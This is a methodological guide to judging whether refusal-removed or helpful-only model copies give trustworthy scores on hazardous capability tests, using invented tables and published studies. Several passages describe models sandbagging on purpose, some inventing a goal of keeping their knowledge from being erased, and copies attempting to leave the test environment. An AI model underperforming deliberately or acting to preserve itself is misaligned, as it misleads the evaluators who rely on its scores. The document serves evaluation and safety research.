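A model may know the answer and be willing to give it but still not do its best. In Khursheed and colleagues' arithmetic test, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged more than the ordinary version, and the written reasoning helps explain why. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and ignored the bait, while the helpful-only version put its assigned goal ahead of accuracy.

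The evaluator can test a copy for this by giving both models the same easy problems under two sets of instructions. Here is an example with invented scores.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Instructions that make a high score costly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 95 |
| Copy | 97 | 79 |

Instructions that attach a bad consequence to scoring well lower the original model's score by 3 points and the score of the copy without refusals by 18, so the copy sandbags by 15 points more. The two models score nearly the same with neutral instructions, so this copy would probably make a full effort on a hazardous test that doesn't mention goals or consequences.

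Neutral instructions reduce the risk of sandbagging but don't remove it. Khursheed and colleagues trained helpful-only models, some of which sandbagged even without an assigned goal because they had invented one in their written reasoning, such as keeping their knowledge from being erased. Reading the reasoning behind wrong answers to easy questions can reveal this, if the model writes its reasons down.

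A model's effort can also fall without deliberate underperformance. On long tasks, the evaluator can record how many tool calls each model makes, how much it reasons and how often it gives up with time remaining. A copy that makes 40 tool calls on a harmless debugging task but only 12 on a hazardous task of similar difficulty may be putting less effort into the hazardous one.

Answer length alone is a poor measure of effort. Carleo and colleagues' smallest copy wrote more direct answers than its original and completed more valid programs on the shorter tasks (95% against 85%), because the original often ran out of tokens. A better test is to repeat a sample of tasks with a larger token budget and a plain instruction to keep trying. If the copy's score rises much more than the original's on harmless tasks, the earlier run understated what the copy could do.

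### Which shifts could change a score

The evaluator should choose checks that match the features of the hazardous test, because not every shift matters for every test.

| Shift in the copy | Hazardous tests it could affect | Check on harmless material |
|---|---|---|
| More optimism | Agent tasks where the model decides when it has finished | Show both models finished work, half of it faulty, and ask whether it succeeded |
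| Different stated confidence | Tests that give marks for confidence | Compare stated confidence with actual accuracy |
| Accepting false claims | Conversations, or questions with misleading material | Ask the same questions with and without a wrong suggestion |
| Inventing results | Agent tasks marked from the model's own report | Include impossible tasks and things that don't exist |
| More guessing | Tests that deduct marks for wrong answers or give credit for lucky ones | Count correct, wrong and unattempted answers separately |
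| Sandbagging | Tests that mention goals or consequences | Vary the instructions on easy problems |
| Giving up early | Long tasks with tools | Compare tool calls, and repeat some tasks with a larger budget |

Evaluators also need to run each check on the original model, since it may behave the same way. If both models accept a false suggestion 30% of the time, this lowers both scores and doesn't make the copy a worse substitute. If the copy accepts it 50% of the time and the original 30%, the simplest remedy may be to remove misleading suggestions from the hazardous test, unless resisting them is part of the skill being tested.

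## Comparing both models on the hazardous test itself

Drift checks and ordinary benchmarks use harmless material, so they don't show how removing refusals affected the model's hazardous knowledge. The evaluator can get more direct evidence by giving both models the hazardous test and separating the items the original model refused from those it answered. Here is an invented result for 200 items.

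| Items | Number | Original correct | Copy correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answered | 80 | 48 (60%) | 44 (55%) |
| Original refused | 120 | 0 | 54 (45%) |
| All | 200 | 48 (24%) | 98 (49%) |

The copy gets 50 more items right than the original, but this difference combines two effects. On the 80 items that the original answered, the copy should score the same, so its 4 fewer correct answers suggest that removing the refusals damaged it. On the 120 items that the original refused, the copy's 54 correct answers are an estimate of how many the original could have answered correctly.

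That estimate is probably low, because a damaged copy will also have got some of the refused items wrong that the original could have got right. On the items the original answered, the copy got 44 right and the original got 48, so the copy scored 92% as high. If the damage was equally severe on the refused items, the original could have got about 54 / 0.92 = 59 of them right. Its total if it had refused nothing would then be 107 of 200, or about 53%, compared with the copy's 49%.

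This correction is rough because the first row has few items. If the copy lost 9 of the original's correct answers and gained 5 others, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −12.6 to +2.6 points. The copy may be undamaged, or it may have lost a fifth of the original's accuracy. If it had scored well above the original on these items, the evaluator would have to consider whether it had learned something new. If the original refuses everything, as Carleo and colleagues' largest model did, the first row is empty and the test can't measure damage.

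The original model may also underperform on items it answers. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked a Gemma model and its refusal-removed copy to name the type of weakness in samples of code. Both gave usable answers about 97% of the time. With neutral wording, the original was right on 23.0% of the samples and the copy on 18.0%, which looks like damage to the copy. When the prompt added that the security review was authorised, the original fell to 17.3% and the copy scored 18.8%. With 400 samples per wording, some of this may be noise. But if security language does lower the original's accuracy, a damaged copy could still match it on the answered items.

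### Why the answered items may not represent the rest

The correction assumes that the items the original refused are like the ones it answered, apart from the refusal. In the table, the copy gets 55% of the items the original answered right and 45% of those it refused. The refused items may be harder, removing refusals may have damaged hazardous knowledge more than other knowledge, or the copy may be hedging. An evaluator who ignored the refused items and applied the original's 60% to the whole test would estimate 120 correct answers, 13 more than the corrected figure.

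Published figures can have the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on one biology test with refusals excluded, alongside its refusal rate. Readers can see from the refusal rate how much of the test the accuracy figure leaves out, but not whether the omitted questions were harder.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks based on software flaws. Each task asks the model, in three phases, to explain a flaw, demonstrate it and turn it into a working attack. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the lower-risk requests it complied with, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60.3%. Saebo and colleagues attribute this difference to Opus 5.5's greater capability. But Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of lower-risk requests, all of them requests for explanations, and Opus 4.8 complied with more. The two success rates therefore cover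 different requests, and Opus 5.5 may have answered easier ones.

Carleo and colleagues' comparison of an original model with its copy on the longer programs has a similar weakness. Scoring the copy on only the programs the original answered would have been fairer.

The refused items also may not be the most hazardous. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests to demonstrate a flaw but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 16 set-ups tested refused legitimate biology tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. The legitimate tasks contained more alarming words, which probably triggered the refusals.

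Running the original model several times helps because it will answer some items in one run and refuse them in another. The evaluator can use those items to compare the copy with the original near the point where the original starts refusing. As with matched prompts, the evaluator can also use a third model that rarely refuses to check whether the items the original refused are harder. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused only 5 of Saebo and colleagues' 1,290 phases.

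### Two pairs of models on cybersecurity tests

Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, and a copy of each with its refusals removed on the same cybersecurity tasks. Other publishers had made the copies. The tasks came from CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications, and CyberGym, which tests whether it can reproduce a known bug from a description. Zabihi and Pelaseyed lead Superagent Technologies, a security company that paid part of the study's costs.

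| Comparison | Tasks | Original passed | Copy passed | Only original passed | Only copy passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 | 6 | 20 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Even if the models in all four comparisons were equally able, there would be up to about a 19% chance that at least one result looked significant at the 5% level. Zabihi and Pelaseyed correct for this by multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four. For the GLM result on CyberGym, this raises the p-value from McNemar's test from 0.009 to 0.037. If one of the 20 tasks that only the copy passed had instead had the same result for both models, the corrected p-value would be 0.059, which is not significant at the 5% level.

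The equal totals for GLM on CVE-Bench don't show that the two models perform equally well either. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.4 to +6.4 points, so a fairly large difference in either direction is still possible.

The GLM result on CyberGym is the one that reversed when outside providers served the models. In that set-up, the original passed 69 of the same 120 tasks and the copy passed 56. Across all 1,507 CyberGym tasks, the original passed 812 and the copy 632, so the choice of 120 tasks can't explain the reversal. The original passed three times as many of the 120 tasks with the outside providers as in the main study, so the set-up apparently mattered more than whether the model was the original or the copy.

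Even if the copy's 14-task gain is real, removing the refusals may not have caused it. The split requires items that the original refused, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed found none in excerpts from 650 runs of the original models. On the 20 tasks that only the GLM copy passed, the original ran out of steps 8 times and stopped by itself once, after 37 calls to the model. The other 11 runs have no record of the agent finishing.

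The excerpts were too incomplete to rule out refusals. For 296 of the 650 runs, the labelling model received the instructions and a timeline of tool use but none of the original's prose. Results from Saebo and colleagues give some reason to think refusals were rare. They found almost none in the same DeepSeek original and none in GLM 5.3, a relative of the GLM model in this study. If the originals hardly refuse, removing their refusals can't reveal much. The gain seems more likely to come from chance or some other change in the copy.

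### Gains that have nothing to do with refusals

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four original models with third-party copies on 30 small security tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 150 runs per model. As a control, each model also attempted 12 ordinary coding tasks five times with the same tools. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, with the original first and the copy second. The last column gives the percentage of the copy's security runs with an unsafe action, such as trying to leave the test environment.

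| Model | Security tasks | Ordinary coding | Unsafe actions (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0 / 10.7 | 0.0 / 51.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 3.3 |

The larger Gemma copy outscored the original on the security tasks, but its lead was even larger on ordinary coding, where the original failed all 60 runs. A model of that size should be able to fix some simple bugs, so the original probably had trouble with the test set-up. It also never refused in these runs. The security results alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that safety training had hidden an ability.

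David and Gervais credit a gain to the removal of safety training only if four conditions hold:

1. The copy does better than the original on the same tasks.
2. The original refuses or holds back more than the copy.
3. The original fails at steps that involve security work, and not just at planning or using tools.
4. Ordinary coding tasks show no similar gap.

Both Gemma pairs fail the fourth condition, and the larger pair also fails the second. An evaluator can apply the same conditions to any hazardous test that has a harmless counterpart. The fourth is especially useful because it doesn't depend on detecting refusals.

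### Usefulness and unsafe compliance can move separately

The table above shows that a copy's success and its unsafe actions do not always rise together. In a second study, *Ablating Safety* (2026), David and Gervais measured something similar with written prompts. They tested altered versions of three small Qwen models on 30 defensive security tasks, 20 general tasks and 10 harmful requests. The table below gives averages for the three models on a scale of 0 to 1.

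| Version | Security score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Random edit (control) | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Copy A | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Copy B | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Copy C, trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Copy A is the case Young cites. An evaluator who looked only at its compliance would greatly overestimate how much ability the edit had revealed. The random edit also reduced refusals on the security tasks from 17% to 11%, the same as Copy A's edit, so Copy A's reduction may not come from targeting refusals. Each unsafe-compliance figure is based on only 30 replies, so 0.10 is three replies.

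Removed refusals can't fully explain Copy C's score. The original refused 17% of the security tasks, so even full marks on all of them would have raised its score only from 0.46 to about 0.63. The rest of the gain must come from better answers to questions the original already attempted, which suggests that the training taught the copy something, if only how to score well under the marking scheme. Evaluators can run the same check on any copy, because a gain larger than the original's refusal rate can't come from removed refusals alone.

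Whether the score rose or fell also depended on which prompts were used. After the same kind of edit as Copy A, the largest Qwen model's security score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 on a smaller set of prompts but rose from 0.39 to 0.54 on the full set.

### What agent tests add

When the hazardous test is an agent task, results vary more from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With greedy decoding, the standard deviation still reached 1.8 points, and it would be about twice as large on a test of 120 similar tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other sources of variation, including timeouts, retry rules and tool errors.

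An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one agent gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. A single run of each model is therefore weak evidence about any one task that only the copy solved. Averaging several runs per task, as on ordinary benchmarks, is more reliable.

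Both models also need the same number of attempts. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. Giving the copy five attempts and the original model only one would make the copy look much more capable even if the two were equal.

The size of the budget can change the comparison even when it is the same for both models. In Zabihi and Pelaseyed's CVE-Bench runs, the original DeepSeek model went from 17 tasks passed to 22 at its maximum effort setting, while the copy stayed at 14. They treat this result as exploratory. In the outside providers' CyberGym runs, the GLM copy hit a limit on 805 of the 1,507 tasks and the original on 614.

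Tool errors can look like a lack of skill. In David and Gervais' agent study, the Llama copy failed 124 of 150 security runs through tool errors, compared with 35 for the original. The control software also affects the results. On a subset of the tasks, a strict version rejected badly formatted commands, and the larger Gemma model's original failed all 50 runs through tool errors. A more forgiving version eliminated those errors, but the original still solved nothing, while the copy's successes rose from 5 to 10 of 50. Without the second test, the evaluator could have blamed the original's failures on formatting alone.

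Refusals can come late in an agent task, after the model has done much of the work. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing. In 12 phases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working result before refusing. The original model may therefore score above zero on items it refuses, so the evaluator should grade any files it leaves behind.

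A refusal may come from the provider's service rather than the model. In the same study, 99.5% of the refusals recorded for closed models came from the provider's filters or a switch to another model. If the evaluator runs the original through such a service and the modified copy on their own computer, part of the measured gain will come from avoiding the filter. Running both locally avoids this, if the original's weights are available.

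Wintermute and colleagues separate provider blocks, software errors and genuine attempts before grading. Of their 5,136 runs, 509 produced no scorable result. Leaving out failed runs can bias a comparison if one model crashes more often on hard tasks. Rerunning a task after a software fault, or dropping it for both models, is safer. Running out of budget, misusing a tool and stopping early should still count as failures, with a separate total for each, because they are part of how the model performed.

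## Which thresholds justify using the score

Two cut-offs recur in work on refusal-removed models: a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1 and a handful of refusals per 100 prompts. Both come from work on choosing between versions of a modified model, which is a different task from showing what the original can do.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed the refusals from 13 open-weight models. For each model, they had many candidate versions and discarded any with an average first-token KL of 0.1 or more on 32 harmless prompts. Of the candidates that also met two technical conditions, they kept the one least inclined to refuse. The limit was meant to exclude candidates that behaved very differently from the original model on harmless prompts, but they give no reason for choosing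 0.1 where they describe the rule. The 13 versions they kept had KL values between 0.014 and 0.092.

As evidence that the copies had kept their abilities, they used benchmarks rather than this limit. They reported that, for all but two models, every score was within the 99% confidence interval of the original's. This is also a cut-off, but a weak one, because even a large loss can fall inside the interval on a small test. It can also miss a small loss that recurs across models. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families, yet at least four of those five scores were inside the interval.

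Young also used the limit of 0.1 to select copies, but first-token KL below that limit gave almost no indication of lost ability. The limit also affected the study's conclusions. When Young tried limits from 0.05 to 1.0 on the selection prompts, one comparison between two groups of copies changed direction in three of the four main pairs of models.

A copy with more drift can be the better substitute. For one Qwen model, the best copy that Young selected refused 14.0% of the held-out harmful prompts, while another publisher's copy refused 1.4%. The second copy had drifted further over whole answers, but its average benchmark score was within a point of the original's.

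The refusal cut-off has even less support. Arditi and colleagues kept the version that refused least, without setting a maximum refusal rate, and so did Young. The count also depends on how refusals are detected. Young cites an unreviewed report from a practitioner in which a keyword list found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language-model judge found more than 33. The wording of the system prompt matters too. When Arditi and colleagues tested one Llama copy with 12 system prompts, its rate of harmful compliance averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. A Qwen copy averaged 76.7% on the same prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

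### Whether anyone publishes acceptance criteria

No evaluator, laboratory or government institute seems to have published numerical criteria that a refusal-removed or helpful-only model must meet before its score can be used. The search for such criteria was limited mostly to research papers and some of Anthropic's documents, so they may exist elsewhere.

Bowen and colleagues come closest to setting a threshold. They ask that an unmitigated model match or exceed the released one where no refusals occur, and that it comply fully with every request it is able to fulfil. They do not say how close the match must be or how to confirm that refusals are absent, but they criticise Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often those versions refused.

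In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as one that includes no safeguards. Readers can't tell from this description how closely the version matches the released model in other respects.

Developers publish numerical thresholds for dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists helpful-only models and "rule-in/out thresholds" among the methods Anthropic reports. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the developer treats a dangerous ability as absent, so that judgment can be no more reliable than the model's score.

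### Working back from the decision

A more useful threshold starts from the decision that the score will support. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the original, were it willing to answer, would score below 70% on a hazardous test. The copy scores 52% on 200 items. The original's score could be higher for several reasons, so the evaluator adds an allowance for each:

upper bound = observed score + refused items + hedged items + damage + sampling error

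| Source of error | Evidence | Allowance (points) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 104 marks out of 200 | | 52.0 |
| Refused items | The copy declined 8 items, and the evaluator counts them all as correct | 4.0 | 56.0 |
| Hedged items | 10 partial answers got half marks, and the evaluator gives them full marks | 2.5 | 58.5 |
| Damage | Ordinary benchmarks rule out a loss of 3 points or more | 3.0 | 61.5 |
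| Sampling error | 200 items, one-sided 95% limit | 5.8 | 67.3 |

The last allowance is 1.645 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or 0.058. The total is roughly 67%, which supports the claim that the original model would score below 70%, but not below 60%.

To support the lower figure, the evaluator would need both more test items and a copy that refuses and hedges less. More items alone would not be enough, because the other allowances already bring the total to 61.5%. The present copy scored 54.4% on the items it answered in full (99 marks on 182 items). Even if a better copy answered every item and scored at that rate, the test would need about 1,000 items to bring the upper bound down to 60%.

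Counting every refused item as correct is deliberately pessimistic. If the original would do as well on those items as the copy did on the rest, the allowance would be about 2 points instead of 4. But refused items can differ from the others, and the extra 2 points make little difference here. The pessimistic assumption raises the bound far more when refusals are common. If the copy refused 33% of the items, as in the practitioner's report, the bound would rise to at least 96%.

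How evaluators treat refusals can also change a model's ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in independent tests, Claude Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, but its standing dropped significantly where evaluators scored refusals as failures.

The same sum gives a threshold for each check, so a single cut-off for refusals can't suit every copy. With a 70% limit, a score of 52% and a sampling allowance of 5.8 points, 12.2 points remain for refusals, hedges and damage together. A copy that scores 30% has about 35 points left, so it could refuse a tenth of the items and its score would still support the claim. A copy that scores 62% has just over 2 points left, so with the same refusal rate its score could not support the claim.

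The bound holds with at least 90% confidence, not 95%, because the damage and sampling allowances each have up to a 5% chance of being too small. If the claim is only about these 200 items, not the wider set of questions they represent, the evaluator can replace the sampling allowance with one for variation between runs.

### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that damage on harmless tests is at least as large as damage on the hazardous test. Results from Arditi and colleagues are a reason to doubt this. The table shows the average change in score for the largest model in each of the five families.

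| Benchmark | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.4 |
| ARC | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | +0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.1 |

One proposed explanation for TruthfulQA's different result is that its questions cover subjects close to what models refuse to discuss, such as misinformation and conspiracy theories. If that is right, the damage from removing refusals may grow as questions get closer to the refused subjects, and an allowance for damage based on MMLU would be too small for a test on hazardous subjects.

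However, the drop may reflect only a change in how the copies choose between options, not lost knowledge. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* cites a finding that simple tricks can reach two-thirds accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice items without seeing the question.

The evaluator can show how much the claim depends on this assumption by calculating how much damage would make it fail. In the example, the original model's score stays below 70% if damage on the hazardous test is less than 5.7 points. A reader who thinks hazardous knowledge could suffer twice as much as general knowledge would allow for 6 points of damage and reject the claim.

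The hedging allowance assumes that graders found all the hedged answers. A second classifier checked the replies that Young's main judge had not labelled as refusals, including those from copies of the larger models, and judged only 75.1% of them harmful. Some of the others may have been full answers to mild requests, but some probably withheld the substance. If a fifth of the answers in the example were hedged and had lost half their marks, the allowance would be 10 points and the bound about 75%.

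An evaluator cannot set a sensible allowance for faults that could lower the score by any amount. These include sandbagging, false answers that a developer has trained into the model, and errors in the test set-up. The evaluator has to check for them separately, and the bound means little if there is a real chance that one of them is present.

The bound also applies only when the original model is run with the same prompts, tools and budget. Bowen and colleagues point out that better prompting or new supporting software might improve its performance.

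### Why a low score needs more support than a high one

The evaluator can also calculate how low the original's score might be. Refusals, hedges and damage can only have lowered the copy's score, so they don't matter here. The remaining concerns are sampling error and anything the copy gained when its maker removed the refusals. If the benchmarks rule out a gain of 3 points or more, the lower bound is

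52 − 5.8 − 3 = 43.2%

The original could therefore score 15 points more than the copy but only 9 points less. The difference grows with every refused or hedged item. If a copy refuses a third of the items, a score of 60% still shows that the original can do a lot, but a score of 10% shows very little about the original's ability.

A high score is strong evidence of ability unless fine-tuning taught the copy the answers. Ordinary benchmarks can't rule this out, because a copy could learn a few hundred facts about one hazardous subject without improving at anything else. The evaluator therefore needs to see the training data, or a description of it. Lenient marking and lucky guesses can also raise a score, so the evaluator needs to check for them.

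Developers rely on low scores as well as high ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version "remained well below the capability needed" to run an influence operation autonomously. That conclusion holds only if the model complied fully and performed as well as it could. Earlier helpful-only Claude models showed sandbagging and leftover refusals, so neither condition can be assumed.

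The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored much higher on Anthropic's influence-campaign test, within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated (so easy that it can't tell strong models apart) and uses simulated people as its targets. These doubts are about the test, so they would remain even if the helpful-only version were a perfectly faithful copy of the original model.

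Wrongly concluding that a model is safe can also be harder to correct than wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. In the scheme that Bowen and colleagues propose, a model is probably safe to release with open weights if its unmitigated version shows no dangerous capabilities and the released version consistently refuses dangerous requests. If the developer learned after release that the first finding came from a damaged copy, it could not take the weights back. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous can still test it again and release it later.

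### Pass marks, grades or a range

With strict gates, the evaluator discards a copy's score if the copy fails any check. Evaluators can set gates in advance, which makes it harder to excuse a failing copy whose score they like. Gates are also simple for a regulator to enforce. But, as with requiring parity on every benchmark, each added gate makes it more likely that a good copy fails one by chance. Gates also treat a copy just inside a limit as sound and one just outside it as worthless, whatever they scored on the hazardous test.

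An evaluator can instead grade their confidence in the score as high, moderate or low, which lets them combine different kinds of evidence and account for how serious a failure is. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar change in how Anthropic assesses capabilities, with its February 2026 policy putting less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. But two evaluators can mean different things by "moderate", and readers can't check what either meant. Bowen and colleagues complain that companies' published results are often too vague to inform policy, and recommend reporting against thresholds as a minimum.

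The third option is to report a range, such as 43% to 67%, with no pass mark. Different readers can then use the same result for different decisions. Someone who plans to prepare for misuse once a model can score 40% should start now, while the developer with a 70% limit can go ahead. Readers can also see which check to improve, because each allowance is visible. The main drawback is that the range can look more complete than it is, since it doesn't widen for faults that have no allowance. Readers may also quote whichever end suits them.

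A range combined with a few pass/fail checks seems best. The checks should cover faults that widening the range can't account for, such as the wrong parent model, a mismatched prompt, unexplained sandbagging or a large share of garbled answers. The range can account for refusals, hedges and measured damage. Whoever makes the decision should still set their own limit before seeing the result.

### What to do after a failed check

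The first step is to check the set-up for faults, since a wrong template or a missing setting is much easier to fix than a damaged model. If the files and prompts match, a control model can help locate the cause. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* trained control models on the same amount of harmless data. They did not become noticeably misaligned, so fine-tuning in general probably did not cause the side effects.

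If the fault is in the modified model, its maker may be able to correct it, but the evaluator then has to rerun every check on the new version. The prompts that revealed the fault are no longer held out, so the evaluator also needs new ones. More training can make the fault worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a helpful-only GPT-4o, used for internal evaluations, that recommended suicide to users unprompted. Further training on harmless human-written data amplified this behaviour.

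Another option is to test a second copy that someone else made independently. The more the two copies differ in their makers and training data, the less likely they are to share a fault. In brief experiments for *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, the amount of misalignment depended on which model had written the training answers, even with identical prompts. Repeating the process with a new random seed can change the refusal rate a lot but may reproduce the same damage. A helpful-only model from the developer is worth requesting, though it needs the same checks.

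If two copies have lost different abilities, the evaluator can take the better result on each item, counting it as correct when either copy gets it right. This also raises the score that guessing alone can produce. On four-option questions, two copies that know nothing would each score 25%, but their combined score would be 44%.

Running each copy twice shows how much of the gain is luck. Here is an invented example.

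| Runs | Items that at least one run got right (%) |
|---|---|
| Copy A, one run | 52 |
| Copy B, one run | 50 |
| Copy A, two runs | 57 |
| Copy B, two runs | 55 |
| One run of each copy | 62 |

Combining two runs of the same copy gives 56% on average, and combining one run of each copy gives 62%. The 6-point difference comes from the copies succeeding on different items. Adding this difference to the copies' average single-run score of 51% gives a corrected score of 57%. For the two copies with no knowledge, the same calculation gives 25%, as it should.

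Apart from sampling error, the score from using the better copy on every item is at least the corrected score (57%) and at most the uncorrected score (62%). An evaluator should therefore start from 57% to show that the original has an ability, and from 62% to show that it lacks the ability. Both calculations assume that neither copy learned anything new.

If none of this works, the evaluator may still be able to report a lower or upper bound. A copy that failed because it refuses too much or has lost ability still supports a lower bound, such as "the original can score at least 43%". A copy that failed because it scores higher than the original on harmless benchmarks may have learned something new, so its score can't show what the original knows. That score can still support an upper bound if the copy refuses and hedges little. If the problem is sandbagging, the score supports only a lower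 bound.

### What to report

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes and rendered prompts | The wrong parent model, an altered template or mismatched settings | What the change in the weights did | Hashes of both models, software versions, decoding settings and every mismatch |
| First-token KL | A broken file or a change in how replies begin | Errors later in the answer, or how much ability the copy has lost | Direction of the calculation, prompts used, average and largest values |
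| Teacher-forced divergence | Drift over whole answers | Whether the drift matters, or what happens on prompts the original refuses | Formula, source of the answers, and the tokens with the most drift |
| Ordinary benchmarks | Loss or gain in the skills they test | Damage limited to hazardous subjects, or whether a drop comes from the answer format | Margin fixed in advance, 90% interval, and answers lost and gained for each benchmark |
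| Refusal audit | How often the copy openly declines | Hedged, false or half-hearted answers | Prompts, detector, agreement with people, and the rate with its interval |
| Hedging audit | Answers that leave out the substance | Whether the copy is withholding or doesn't know, unless matched mild questions are available | Share of partial answers, marks lost, and results by language and format |
| Blind grading and effort checks | Poor written answers, sandbagging and giving up early | Falsified details that the marking key doesn't cover | Grader agreement, instructions given to the models, and the budget for each task |
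| Both models on the hazardous test | Damage on items that the original answers | Damage on items that the original refuses | Results for answered and refused items separately, with the number of runs |
| Error budget | The highest and lowest scores that the evidence allows | Faults that have no allowance | Every allowance and its source, the training data, and the amount of damage at which the claim would fail |
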